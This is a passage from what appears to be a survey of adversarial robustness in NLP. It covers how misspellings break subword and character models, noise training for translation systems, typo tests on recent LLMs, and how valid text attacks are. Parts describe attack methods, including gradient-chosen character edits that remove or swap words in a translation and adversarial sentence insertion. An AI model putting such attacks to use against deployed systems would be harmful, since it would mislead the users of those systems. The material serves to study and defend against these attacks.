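3. It repeats the second step a set number of times, usually tens of thousands.

To process a new word, the system splits it into letters and applies the merges it has learned, in the same order. In an example from Sennrich and colleagues, the method learns from the words "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider". It merges "r" with the end mark, then "l" with "o", "lo" with "w", and "e" with the final "r". The new word "lower" becomes two known tokens, "low" and "er".

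Suppose someone types "lwoer" instead of "lower". The letters "l" and "o" are no longer adjacent, so the merges that would form "low" can't apply, and the word becomes four tokens ("l", "w", "o" and "er") instead of two. Each token has its own vector, and nothing in the vectors for "l", "w" and "o" marks them as a scrambled "low". The system would have to learn that connection from examples, and clean training text has hardly any.

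The same thing happens with full-sized vocabularies. In an example from Heigold and colleagues, "used" is a single token, but "uesd" becomes "u", "es" and "d". Modern language models still use subword tokens. In an example from *TokSuite* (2025), "doctor" is a single token for one model, but the misspelling "doctro" becomes "doc" and "tro". *TokSuite* also reports that vocabularies with more whole words tend to be more vulnerable, since a single error is enough to break up a familiar word.

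### Why one wrong letter disturbs a character filter

CharCNN has no fixed vocabulary of tokens on the input side, but its filters depend on letter order too. Each letter has a vector, and a filter has six sets of weights, one for each place in a window of six letters. The filter slides along the word and passes on its strongest response:

y = maxᵢ tanh(b + h₁·cᵢ + h₂·cᵢ₊₁ + … + h₆·cᵢ₊₅)

Here cᵢ is the vector of the letter at position i, h₁ to h₆ are the filter's weights, and b is a constant. Kim and colleagues explain that each filter in effect picks out a particular sequence of letters. The 1,000 responses together represent the word.

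If a wrong letter with vector c′ replaces the letter c at place k in the window, the sum inside the brackets changes by

hₖ·(c′ − c)

A ten-letter word has five windows of six letters, leaving aside any padding at its ends, and both middle letters are in all five. One wrong letter in the middle therefore disturbs every window. If two neighbouring letters c and c′ change places instead, the sum changes by

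(hₖ − hₖ₊₁)·(c′ − c)

This is zero if the filter has the same weights at both places, but a filter that detects a particular sequence needs different weights at different places. Training favours such filters on clean text, where letter order is reliable. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues, 2019) gives the same explanation in words: when noise disrupts the sequences that the filters match, the word's vector may change radically.

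### Averaging the letters

Belinkov and Bisk tried two repairs. The first makes letter order irrelevant. Their system meanChar represents a word by the average of its letter vectors:

m = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) / n

"Noise", "nosie" and "iones" all have the same average, so scrambling a word's letters can't affect the translation. But different words can also have the same average. In German, "nie" (never) and "ein" (a) consist of the same three letters, so the system has to use the rest of the sentence to tell them apart.

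| Source language | Clean or scrambled | Keyboard | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 34.26 | 4.27 | 12.58 |
| German | 27.53 | 3.34 | 9.41 |
| Czech | 3.73 | 2.06 | 3.25 |

On fully scrambled German text, meanChar scores 27.53 and charCNN scores 1.02. On clean text, meanChar scores about 7 points lower than charCNN. MeanChar fails almost completely on Czech, and Belinkov and Bisk tentatively attribute this to the language's complex word forms.

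Averaging does not protect against wrong letters. A keyboard error changes a five-letter word's average by only (c′ − c)/5, but the German score falls to 3.34. The rest of the network apparently depends on exact averages, perhaps because many unrelated words have similar averages.

Training meanChar on noisy text gave erratic results. A system trained on keyboard errors scored 29.75 on such errors in French but only 8.84 in German. When trained on a mixture of scrambling, keyboard errors and natural errors, the French system scored about 3 on every test. Because meanChar averages a word's letters, it represents scrambled and clean text identically, so adding scrambled text should have made training easier. This suggests that training sometimes failed, in which case the low scores are weak evidence about whether an average of letters can represent noisy words.

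### Training charCNN on noise

The second repair is adversarial training. Belinkov and Bisk replaced charCNN's whole training text with a noisy version. To mix several kinds of noise, they chose one at random for each sentence. The table gives the BLEU scores for German.

| Training text | Clean | Swap | Middle scramble | Full scramble | Keyboard | Natural | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
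| Clean | 34.79 | 9.25 | 8.37 | 1.02 | 6.40 | 14.02 | 12.31 |
| Full scramble | 33.65 | 33.44 | 33.75 | 33.56 | 3.00 | 14.47 | 25.31 |
| Keyboard | 32.87 | 10.13 | 8.39 | 1.16 | 33.28 | 13.88 | 16.62 |
| Natural | 25.79 | 8.20 | 5.73 | 0.93 | 4.80 | 34.59 | 13.34 |
| Scramble and keyboard | 32.03 | 31.57 | 31.32 | 31.58 | 31.23 | 15.59 | 28.89 |
| All three | 31.29 | 30.93 | 30.54 | 30.04 | 29.81 | 31.60 | 30.70 |

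Each system does well on the kind of noise it was trained on. After training on fully scrambled words, charCNN scores 33.56 on such words, about a point less than the original system scores on clean text. The scrambled letters of a word, together with its context, evidently contain nearly all the information the system needs. The original system failed on scrambled words because it had not learned to use that information.

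This protection extends to milder noise of the same type but not to harsher noise. Training on full scrambling also protects against swaps and scrambled middles. Training on swaps alone raises the score for scrambled middles to 29.03 but leaves the score for full scrambling at 2.19.

Robustness to the type of noise used in training doesn't extend to other types. A model trained on full scrambling scores 14.47 on natural errors, barely above the 14.02 it scores without any noise training, and its score on keyboard errors falls from 6.40 to 3.00. BiDAF had shown the same weakness after Jia and Liang retrained it, resisting little beyond distractors like those in its training data.

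The mixture of all three types gives the best average, 30.70, though the average somewhat favours training on scrambled text because three of the six tests involve scrambling. The system trained on this mixture also produced a better translation of the Cambridge text, but its output includes "it doesn't matter which technology in a word" where the original refers to order. Its score on clean text is 3.5 points lower than the original system's, and the loss is larger in French and Czech. The retrained systems of Heigold and colleagues lost much less, probably because half of their retraining sentences were clean.

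### What the filters learned

CharCNN's filters normally depend on letter order, so Belinkov and Bisk wanted to know how it had learned to handle scrambled words. The formula for a swap suggests that it may have learned filters with equal weights at all six places. For such a filter, hₖ − hₖ₊₁ is zero, so swaps within a window have no effect. The filter adds up the letters in its window, much as meanChar does for the whole word.

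To see whether training had produced such filters, they measured how much the weights varied across the six places. Each letter vector has 25 numbers, so each filter has six weights for each of these. For filter j and vector component d, the variance is

vⱼ,d = (1/6) · Σₖ (hⱼ,ₖ,d − h̄ⱼ,d)²

where h̄ⱼ,d is the average of the six weights. They then averaged the variances over the 1,000 filters, which gave 25 values for each trained system.

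The variances were by far the smallest after training on scrambled words. They were large after training on keyboard or natural errors, where letter order is still informative, and in between after training on the mixture. The small variances fit the explanation well, because the system trained on scrambled words had come close to computing a sum.

Belinkov and Bisk speculated that different filters in the mixed system handle different kinds of noise. Their analysis can't confirm this because it averages the variance of the weights over all the filters. A medium average could mean that some filters have nearly equal weights and others very unequal ones, or that all are in between. The variance also depends on the size of the weights, so a filter with small weights has a low variance even if those weights differ greatly in proportion. Comparing individual filters, or removing those with nearly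 equal weights and running the system again, would be a more direct test.

### Learning natural errors or learning a list

In the table above, only the systems that had natural errors in their training text translated natural errors well. The system trained only on natural errors scored 34.59 on them, almost the same as the original system scored on clean text. But the errors in its training and test texts came from the same lookup table, so it may simply have learned the entries.

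The German training text has about 4 million words, and the program replaced 37% of them, or about 1.5 million. The table contains only about 3,400 errors (1,344 words with 2.5 errors each), so each error occurs some 440 times on average. That is probably often enough for the model to learn "Trozdem" as another spelling of "Trotzdem" (nevertheless).

The same system's score on clean text supports this reading. It was only 25.79, nearly nine points lower than on misspelled text. The program had replaced every word listed in the table with a misspelling, so the training text contained almost no correct spellings of those words. The systems trained on natural errors in French and Czech also did worse on clean text than on misspelled text.

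Belinkov and Bisk acknowledge in a footnote that some of the same replacements inevitably occur in both the training and test texts. They checked that this didn't reduce the share of test words absent from the training text. That share was about the same for natural errors as for clean text, and higher for every kind of synthetic noise.

The share of unknown words stayed the same, so the replacements had not made the test easier than ordinary translation by leaving fewer of them. But this also shows that the system had already been trained on most of the misspellings in the test. If they had been new, the share would have risen sharply, as it did for synthetic noise. To test whether training on natural errors helps with unfamiliar ones, the researchers would have had to divide the table of errors and keep some misspellings of each word for the test.

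The high scores on natural noise therefore show that charCNN can learn a fixed list of misspellings. The finding that training on synthetic noise gives almost no protection against natural errors is better supported, because those systems did not benefit from any overlap between training and test errors.

### What kinds of mistakes people make

To explain that finding, Belinkov and Bisk examined about 40 of the German errors by hand. They classed 34% as phonetic, where the writer spelled the word as it sounds, and 32% as omitted letters, as in "erfaren" for "erfahren". The rest included wrong verb forms, swapped letters and inserted letters. They concluded that generating realistic synthetic noise would probably require more knowledge of sounds and grammar.

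The sample is small, so each percentage could be off by about 15 points. The two main categories also overlap. "Trozdem" and "gekrigt" (for "gekriegt") count as phonetic errors, but each is also missing a letter, so a program that deletes letters at random would sometimes produce the same misspellings.

*On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation* (Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou, 2018) classified the natural errors by the edits needed to produce them. Replacing, inserting, deleting or swapping letters accounted for 80% of the German errors, 70% of the French and 64% of the Czech. A single swap was the least common of these edits in all three languages, but Belinkov and Bisk's synthetic noise included swaps and left out deletions and insertions. Karpukhin and colleagues later added both and got much better results on natural errors, so the gap between synthetic and natural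 noise came partly from the choice of edits.

### Choosing the letters with gradients

Belinkov and Bisk altered letters at random. Ebrahimi and colleagues built a white-box counterpart, using the system's gradients to find the most harmful edits. They represent each character as a list of numbers, one for each letter of the alphabet, with a 1 for the letter that is there and 0 for all others. The effect of replacing letter a with letter b is then approximately

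∂J/∂x_b − ∂J/∂x_a

where J measures how wrong the translation is and x_a and x_b are the list's entries for the two letters. One pass through the network and one computation of gradients give estimates for every possible replacement, and similar formulas cover insertions, deletions and swaps. The estimates correlate moderately with the true effects (0.61), which is good enough to rank the edits.

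They also excluded any change that produced another word in the system's vocabulary. For example, if "nacht" (night) becomes "nackt" (naked), the system would be correct to translate it as "naked".

When they made one edit in every word, the gradients helped surprisingly little. The table gives BLEU scores for German for a system similar to charCNN. This system scores 31.81 on clean text under slightly different settings.

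| Edit in every word | Chosen at random | Chosen with gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 6.87 | 4.50 |
| Insertion | 4.31 | 3.91 |
| Deletion | 5.73 | 5.63 |
| Swap | 4.74 | 4.94 |

Random edits already ruin the translation, so a more sophisticated attack can do little further damage. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore argue that the drop in BLEU score is a poor way to compare attacks on such a fragile system. They also point out that some wrong translations are much worse than others. In 2017, Facebook's system translated an Arabic "good morning" as "attack them", which led to a wrongful arrest.

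Their two harder goals were to remove a chosen word from the translation while leaving the rest intact, and to replace a chosen word with another. Gradients made a large difference here. To remove a word from a German sentence's translation, successful white-box attacks changed 1.9 characters on average, while random changes needed 6.5. The white-box attack also used about a quarter as many queries. In one replacement, changing "Psychotherapeut" to "Psy6hothearpeiut" made the system call a man a psychopath instead of a therapist. Replacement was much harder than removal, especially when the system gave the new word a low probability.

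Ebrahimi and colleagues also tested how broadly adversarial training protects a system. They used Belinkov and Bisk's scripts to train one system on the mixture of scrambling, keyboard errors and natural errors, and compared it with systems trained on their own edits. In the table, "random edits" are replacements, insertions, deletions and swaps in the proportions found in natural errors, with one edit per word. "Gradient edits" follow the same proportions, but the gradients determine the letters.

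| Training text (German) | Clean | Natural | Keyboard | Full scramble | Random edits | Gradient edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 31.81 | 17.24 | 10.36 | 4.20 | 6.78 | 5.50 |
| Belinkov and Bisk's mixture | 29.22 | 29.78 | 27.83 | 28.88 | 10.30 | 6.14 |
| Random edits | 28.27 | 20.22 | 23.84 | 6.29 | 27.35 | 10.79 |
| Gradient edits | 31.81 | 21.72 | 26.23 | 7.75 | 27.38 | 26.51 |
| Gradient edits, natural and scrambled | 31.54 | 31.11 | 23.91 | 28.95 | 26.38 | 25.06 |

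The score of the model trained on Belinkov and Bisk's noise mixture falls to 10.30 when the test includes edits missing from its training, although the mixture had seemed to protect against everything. Its score on gradient edits is even lower, at 6.14, but Ebrahimi and colleagues made those edits in text that already contained the mixture's own noise.

Training on gradient edits protects against a wider range of errors. It raises the score for keyboard errors from 10.36 to 26.23 and doesn't lower the score on clean text, probably because the training also included clean sentences. It takes about three times as long as ordinary training.

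This system's score of 21.72 on natural errors is better evidence of robustness than the 29.78 for Belinkov and Bisk's mixture, because this system was trained without the lookup table. It recovers about 4.5 of the 14.6 points that the original system lost to natural errors. The last system in the results table scores 31.11, but its training text, like the mixture's, contained errors from the lookup table.

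## Later tests of noise in translation and language models

Belinkov and Bisk found that training on synthetic noise gave almost no protection against mistakes people really make, but in 2019 Karpukhin and colleagues found that it can protect a system quite well. They used a transformer, a newer kind of network, but computed its word vectors with letter filters like charCNN's. In training, each word had a 60% chance of staying intact and a 10% chance each of losing a letter, gaining one, having one replaced or having two adjacent letters swapped. The program made new errors on every pass through the data. The training text contained no natural errors, so the system couldn't memorise them as charCNN could.

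The BLEU scores for German to English depend on how many words in the test have natural errors.

| Misspelled words in the test | Clean training | Training with synthetic noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 34.20 | 33.53 |
| 2.4% | 32.73 | 32.95 |
| 9.7% | 27.93 | 31.32 |
| 39.4% | 12.49 | 23.34 |

At the highest noise level, the training recovers half of the lost score in German, 28% in French and 21% in Czech. When 2.4% of words contain errors, which is closer to ordinary writing, the training makes almost no difference.

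### Why deletions matter most

Karpukhin and colleagues then varied the types of error in the training text and tested each system at the highest level of natural noise. The German score was 12.49 with no noise in training and 23.34 with all four types of error.

| Type of error | Training with this type only | Training with the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 17.39 | 14.96 |
| Insertion | 15.00 | 18.81 |
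| Replacement | 11.99 | 20.23 |
| Swap | 14.04 | 23.07 |

When each type of noise is used alone, deletions help most. Leaving deletions out of the mix removes about three quarters of the gain, while leaving out swaps hardly matters. Karpukhin and colleagues suggest that deletions and insertions change the distances between letters, so the filters have to learn to tolerate these shifts. Belinkov and Bisk's synthetic noise included neither deletions nor insertions, which may explain why it gave so little protection.

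The amount of noise probably matters too. Ebrahimi and colleagues also trained a system on random deletions and insertions, but they altered every word. Their system regained only about a fifth of the performance it had lost to natural errors, and it got worse on clean text. The two systems differed in other ways, so this comparison is rough.

The training did not help with social media. Karpukhin and colleagues tried it on MTNT, a test set in which Michel and Neubig paired Reddit posts with professional translations. The score fell from 21.1 to 20.6 for English to French and rose from 23.6 to 24.1 in the other direction. Reddit posts differ from edited text mostly in slang, new words, emoticons and abbreviations. For example, French writers drop five letters when they shorten "catholique" to "catho", but the training never changed more than one letter in a word.

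### Translation models that became robust without special training

Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, asked whether newer systems still need such training. They compared four:

- **OPUS**, a family of small transformers with 74 to 235 million parameters, each trained from scratch on one language pair
- **NLLB**, a translation model with 3.3 billion parameters that covers 202 languages
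- **Tower**, a language model with 7 billion parameters, adapted for translation
- **GPT-3.5**, OpenAI's language model, whose size and training data are not public

None of the three open systems used techniques designed to make it robust to noise.

Peters and Martins altered between 10% and 100% of the words in a set of test sentences and scored the translations with COMET, a neural network trained to match human ratings of translations. COMET compares a translation with the source sentence and a human reference. It is meant to measure similarity of meaning, so it can reward paraphrases that BLEU would penalise. Peters and Martins gave it the clean source sentence, so a translation scored well only if it conveyed what the writer had meant. Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden (2025), in *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard*, treat a COMET difference of more than 0.5 points out of 100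 as meaningful. At about that size, COMET's ranking of two systems matches that of human judges 75% to 80% of the time.

To summarise each system's decline in one number, they fitted a straight line:

COMET(p) − COMET(0) ≈ β · p

Here p is the share of altered words, and β is the COMET-slope. Since the line has to pass through zero, the usual least-squares method gives

β = Σ pᵢdᵢ / Σ pᵢ²

where dᵢ is the change in score at noise level pᵢ. If the decline is roughly linear, β is the number of points a system gains or loses when every word has an error. A slope of −20 means a loss of 20 points.

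The results for English to French were as follows.

| System | Clean score | Swap | Deleted letter | Doubled letter | Keyboard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 87.74 | −71.02 | −64.33 | −47.42 | −73.35 |
| NLLB | 88.11 | −21.81 | −21.56 | −3.60 | −25.07 |
| Tower | 88.79 | −18.70 | −18.64 | −2.88 | −27.13 |
| GPT-3.5 | 88.83 | −4.46 | −7.32 | −1.32 | −8.17 |

The four systems scored within about a point of each other on clean text, but swaps lowered OPUS's score by 16 times as many points as GPT-3.5's. OPUS was also the most fragile system for every other language pair and type of noise. The weakness that Belinkov and Bisk found therefore persists in small systems trained on one language pair, but is much reduced in the larger systems.

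GPT-3.5's lead is much smaller for Korean. When it translates Korean into English, swaps lower its score by 20.89 points, close to NLLB's drop of 22.89.

### Size, languages and training data

The three robust systems are all larger than OPUS and were all trained on several languages, so either difference might explain the result. To check, Peters and Martins ran the English-to-French swap test on M2M-1.2B, another multilingual translation model. It has almost as many parameters as NLLB-1.3B, a smaller version of NLLB. M2M-1.2B lost nearly as much as OPUS, while NLLB-1.3B did about as well as the full NLLB model, so neither size nor multilingual training is enough by itself. Size may still contribute, because an NLLB model with 600 million parameters did worse than NLLB-1.3B.

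Training data is another possible cause, since a model trained on enough web text may have learned to handle the misspellings in it. Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi (2025) favour this explanation in *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data*. They collected real misspellings from Wikipedia's edit history in six languages and tested nine models on three classification tasks. The average loss ranged from 2.3 points for mT5-13B to 4.3 for BLOOM-7B. The mT5 models were trained on by far the most text, including more than three times as much English as Falcon-7B, which lost 3.7 points. But Falcon and BLOOM were trained on more text than two older BERT-like models and still lost more, so the amount of data doesn't fully explain the differences.

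Such losses can mislead. The smallest mT5 model, with 300 million parameters, had the second-smallest average loss of the nine. On textual entailment it lost 4.5 points, about the same as mT5-13B's 4.4, but it started at 69.1% instead of 87.3%. Guessing gives about 33% on this task, so the small model lost an eighth of its advantage over guessing, while the large one lost a twelfth.

Peters and Martins's results offer some indirect support for the data explanation. With swaps, Tower loses 17 to 19 points when it translates from English and 26 to 29 when translating into English. NLLB has no consistent difference between the two directions. Tower is built on Llama 2, a general language model, so its training data may have included more misspelled English than misspelled French or German.

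### Do broken tokens explain the differences?

Peters and Martins used fertility, the average number of tokens per word, to measure how much misspellings break up words. With a keyboard error in every English word, fertility rises from 1.25 to 2.71 for OPUS but only from 1.40 to 2.20 for NLLB. The input to OPUS therefore differs more from its training data. But for GPT-3.5, the most robust system, fertility rises from 1.24 to 2.23, proportionally more than for NLLB.

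Tower and GPT-3.5 split Korean words into very small pieces even when the spelling is correct, so an error changes fewer of the pieces. The table shows the token overlap between clean and fully altered text, and the loss from swaps.

| System | Token overlap (F1) | COMET-slope, Korean to English |
|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 21.6 | −50.02 |
| NLLB | 27.6 | −22.89 |
| Tower | 50.0 | −26.16 |
| GPT-3.5 | 39.5 | −20.89 |

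Tower keeps nearly twice as much of the original token sequence as NLLB but loses slightly more points. Robustness evidently depends on how a model has learned to handle unfamiliar tokens as well as on how many it receives.

### Real errors in social media posts

On MTNT, GPT-3.5 beat OPUS by 3.8 COMET points for English to French, compared with 1.1 on ordinary text. This larger lead fits the results for synthetic noise, but MTNT has no corrected versions of its posts, so slang or unfamiliar topics could explain the difference just as well as misspellings.

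Peters and Martins therefore also used MultiLexNorm, a collection of mostly Twitter posts that people had normalised by hand. It has no reference translations, so they used COMETKiwi, a version of COMET that doesn't need them. If x_c is the corrected post, y_c its translation and y_n the translation of the original post, the loss is

ΔQE = QE(x_c, y_c) − QE(x_c, y_n)

where QE is the COMETKiwi score. For English to German, the loss was 6.54 for OPUS, 2.73 for NLLB, 1.74 for Tower and 1.15 for GPT-3.5. The order was the same for the other three language pairs, although only 7% to 9% of the words in these posts were nonstandard. This is the best evidence in the study that robustness to synthetic noise extends to real writing.

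But it can be unclear what a correct translation of such a post is. Nishimwe and colleagues compared the instructions given to translators for four social media datasets. All four tell translators to correct spelling and grammar, but one turns "gooooaaaal" into a normal word, while the other three keep the stretched spelling in the translation. When they put a dataset's own rules into a language model's prompt, the model's scores on that dataset improved. They left out MTNT because its creators gave no details of their instructions to translators. Small differences in MTNT scores may therefore reflect style as much as accuracy.

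### When correcting the source helps

Belinkov and Bisk had found that a spell-checker repaired only part of the damage to Google's translations. Peters and Martins tested two correctors on English: JamSpell, a fast spell-checker that processes three words at a time, and a 1.2-billion-parameter version of mT5 that they trained to correct whole sentences.

When at least half of the words had errors, correction by mT5 raised OPUS's score by more than 40 points. NLLB and Tower gained less, and GPT-3.5 did slightly worse with correction than without it. A corrector can replace a misspelling with the wrong word, leaving no sign of the error in the text. This hurts GPT-3.5 more than OPUS because GPT-3.5 can usually interpret the original misspelling, while OPUS rarely can.

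Both correctors lowered every system's score on MTNT by at least a point. Michel and Neubig estimated that only about 2% of the English words in MTNT are misspelled, so the correctors had few real errors to fix and could wrongly change many unusual words. Correcting the posts with mT5 improved Tower's translations of 29% of them and harmed 35%.

### Typing errors in questions to language models

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, tested how typos affect reasoning as well as translation. Their program, MulTypo, imitates typing errors in 12 languages. It picks a word of length n with a probability proportional to √n, since people make more mistakes in long words, and then replaces, inserts, deletes or swaps letters according to the local keyboard layout. It swaps two letters only if a typist would type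 them with different hands. It never changes numbers, including number words such as "three". On average, English speakers rated 10 out of 15 sentences with MulTypo's errors as natural, compared with about 5 when the program ignored the keyboard layout.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues tested 18 open models, and every model family did worse as typing errors increased. On MGSM, a set of school arithmetic problems in several languages, the average score of the instruction-tuned Qwen models fell from about 40 to about 27 when 70% of the words had typing errors. Their score on textual entailment hardly changed at an error rate of 10%. The researchers conclude that reasoning suffers more than classification.

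That conclusion partly depends on how one measures the loss. The table gives their results for one model, Gemma 3 4B, averaged over four languages.

| Task | Score with 10% errors | Score with 70% errors | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textual entailment | 55.8 | 43.2 | 33.3 |
| Arithmetic problems | 53.8 | 38.8 | about 0 |

Arithmetic loses 15.0 points and entailment loses 12.6. But entailment loses more than half of its advantage over guessing, while arithmetic loses just over a quarter. Classification can look more robust than it is because its scores can't normally fall far below the level of guessing.

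The source of the errors matters even more. When Zhao, Liu and colleagues used the Wikipedia errors from Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues at the 70% rate, the arithmetic score fell to 16.4 instead of 38.8. Real errors may be harder to read than MulTypo's. But the Wikipedia list includes every case where an edit changed one letter of a word, so it also contains intentional changes of wording, some of which alter the meaning of a problem.

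Larger models usually lost a smaller share of their score. At a 10% error rate, the smallest Gemma model lost 9.9% and the largest lost 3.7%, but the smallest and largest Qwen models both lost 5.7%. Training models to follow instructions raised their scores on clean text without making them more robust.

A high score on clean text doesn't guarantee robustness either. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compares how well 41 models recognise what a user wants. Qwen2-7B was the most accurate on clean requests, but typing errors lowered its score by nearly nine times as many points as they did for Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen2.5-7B lost only 1.3 points. The evaluation used a single random set of errors, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

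### Tests of models from 2025 and 2026

Newer commercial models still lose accuracy when the text contains small errors. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) made small changes to the wording of six multiple-choice tests, including typing errors, extra spaces and missing function words. Using the most harmful type of change for each test, the average loss was 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, compared with 7.1 to 9.4 for six open models. Typing errors alone lowered Opus 4.5's accuracy by only about 2% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. A language model and three human experts checked samples of the changes, and 99.8% of the cases they judged kept all the information needed for the answer.

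In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4, released the same year, on four sets of reading, common-sense and arithmetic questions. They changed one letter in 10% of the words. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Clean | Keyboard errors | Swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 90.8 | 81.5 | 85.8 |
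| GPT-5.4, extended reasoning | 90.5 | 75.8 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 79.8 | 81.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9 | 73.2 | 70.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 58.8 | 47.6 | 45.9 |

Extended reasoning seems to make GPT-5.4 more sensitive to errors, but Zhu and colleagues gave the OpenAI models only 100 questions per task, so chance may explain some of the gap between the two modes. Romanou and colleagues found a small effect in the opposite direction for Claude Opus 4.5, where step-by-step reasoning reduced the average loss from 2.79 to 2.38 points. Neither study includes the leading models of late 2026.

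Some of the arithmetic failures in Zhu and colleagues' test are probably not errors, because their program, unlike MulTypo, could change numbers. If it turns 48 into 84, the problem has a different correct answer, and a model that gives that answer has read the text correctly. Among problems that four open models had solved in their original form, 77% of the answers became wrong when a swap affected a number, compared with 33% when swaps affected only other words. The 33% figure is better evidence of a weakness, and it is still high.

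### Why misspellings disrupt reasoning

Zhu and colleagues attribute the losses to broken tokens. Adding "um" or "you know" lengthened prompts without breaking up any words and had little effect on accuracy. Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) found in *When Is Noise Response Universal?* that changing letters disturbs the sequence of tokens 4 to 10 times as much as deleting the same share of words. A model that reads single characters, and so has no larger tokens to break, was more robust to letter changes.

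The direct test of this explanation gave weak results. Zhu and colleagues compared misspelled problems with problems padded to the same number of tokens. Llama 3.1 8B solved 66.2% of the padded problems, 64.2% of those with keyboard errors and 68.2% of those with swaps. Compared with padding, accuracy was slightly lower with keyboard errors and slightly higher with swaps. These results are also hard to reconcile with the main test, where swaps lowered the same model's accuracy from 69.8% to 42.0%.

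Other results show that the number of fragments alone doesn't determine accuracy. Swaps in 10% of words lowered the arithmetic accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B from 95% to 79%. Errors typical of scanned text, in 20% of words, broke up about three times as many tokens but left accuracy at 93%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that models have learned the fragments that scanning errors produce, though swapped digits could also explain part of the difference. In *Broken Tokens?* (2025), instruction-tuned models could follow correctly spelled instructions split into single characters, but base models could not.

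The fragments still carry information that a model needs. Kukreja and colleagues had reduced the harm from irrelevant sentences by stopping a few attention heads from attending to them, but when Zhu and colleagues weakened attention to unusual tokens in misspelled problems, accuracy fell by up to 31 points. Zhu and colleagues also added misspellings to Shi and colleagues' arithmetic problems, which contain an irrelevant sentence. Accuracy fell by 21.0 points when the misspellings were in the relevant text and by 2.5 points when they were in the irrelevant sentence.

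Attempts to repair the prompts had mixed results, as they had in translation. A spell-checker recovered 30% of the accuracy lost to keyboard errors on yes-or-no reading questions but made answers worse when the errors were swaps. Asking Llama 3.1 8B to correct the text lowered its accuracy on the reading questions from 73% to 13%, because it rewrote the passages that contained the answers. Restoring the original tokens brought accuracy back to its level on clean text, but that requires knowing the original text. When a changed number is still plausible, neither a spell-checker nor a person can tell from the problem alone what the writer meant.

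## How the methods compare: validity, access and what a failure shows

The 2017 methods differ in how much human work and access to the tested system they require, and in how reliably they keep the correct answer unchanged.

| Method | What it changes | Access and queries | Human labour | What keeps the answer correct | Weakness tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AddSent | Adds a sentence to the paragraph | The system's answers; up to 5 queries per question | Handwritten rules; crowdworkers edit and check every sentence | Altered names, numbers and adjectives; the crowdworkers' check | Overstability |
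| AddOneSent | Adds one of the same sentences at random | None | As for AddSent | As for AddSent | Overstability |
| AddAny | Adds ten words to the paragraph | Answer probabilities; up to about 5,400 queries per question | None | No safeguard; a check of 100 examples afterwards | Mostly overstability |
| Latent-space search | Replaces a sentence with a generated one | The system's answers; 100 queries per round of search | None | An assumption that nearby vectors share a label | Meant for oversensitivity, but also catches correct changes of answer |
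| Character noise | Changes letters within words | None | None for synthetic noise; corrected texts for natural noise | Readers' ability to decode misspellings | Oversensitivity |

Because the methods test different weaknesses, a system's score on one is weak evidence of how it would do on another. For example, a system that read every misspelling correctly could still mistake a sentence about NBC for one about ABC.

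### Four ways to keep the answer correct

AddSent relies mainly on its design to keep examples valid, and crowdworkers catch the failures. AddAny has neither safeguard, and its strings are valid only because random words seldom form a statement. Jia and Liang found no invalid strings in a sample of 100, but the true rate of invalid strings could still be as high as about 3%.

Zhao and colleagues only assume that nearby vectors share a label, and this assumption is least safe when the classifier is accurate. Morris and colleagues list the method among paraphrase attacks, which they say preserve meaning by definition, but many of the sentences it generates aren't paraphrases.

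Belinkov and Bisk rely on people being able to understand the misspelled text. Later evidence supports this for light misspelling. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) built *Adversarial GLUE*, a test set drawn from 14 attack methods, and asked five people to label each candidate example from the automatic attacks. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 if people agree no more than by chance and 1 if they always agree. On an entailment dataset, kappa was 0.53 for an attack that misspells important words. It was between 0.24 and 0.39 for seven attacks that replace words or rewrite sentences, including 0.28 for a version of T3, the later method that searches an autoencoder's vectors. But the misspelling attack changed only a few words per text, so the result doesn't show that people can read a text with an error in every word.

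An edit can change the meaning of a text without changing the correct answer. AddSent, for example, adds a new statement to the paragraph, but the answer to the question stays the same. Morris and colleagues give an example of the reverse, in which replacing "why" with "wherefore" preserves the meaning but changes the correct label for a classifier that separates modern from early modern English.

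### How often people disagree with the attackers

Researchers who introduce an attack often run their own tests of it on people, usually on a small scale and with encouraging results. In one such test, reported in *TextHacker* (2022), 20 volunteers labelled 20 film reviews altered by each of three attacks. They gave between 79% and 84.5% of the altered reviews the original label.

Independent evaluations have been less favorable. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports that people classified its altered texts correctly and found them similar to the originals. But when Morris and colleagues later asked whether the attack's changes preserved the meaning, the average rating was only 2.70 out of 5. They think the choice of question matters, because people may call two texts "similar" if only a few words differ, even when those words change the meaning. *Elephant in the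 Room* (2020) also found that most attacks fooled classifiers but often produced unnatural text and did not properly preserve the label.

The harshest estimate comes from Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust!*, who examined four word-replacement attacks on BERT. They showed people single replacements and asked whether each preserved the meaning, on a scale of 1 to 7. They counted an attack as valid only if every replacement in the text scored at least 5, "somewhat agree", and estimated the share of valid attacks as

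P(valid) ≈ Σᵢ p(i) · qⁱ

Here p(i) is the share of attacks that replace i words, and q is the share of single replacements that pass. For TextFooler, the best of the four, q was 0.24 when people saw the surrounding words. An attack that replaces one word would be valid 24% of the time, and one that replaces three words only 1.4%. Hauser and colleagues estimate that about 4% of TextFooler's successful attacks are valid, compared with about 1% of those from an attack called BAE.

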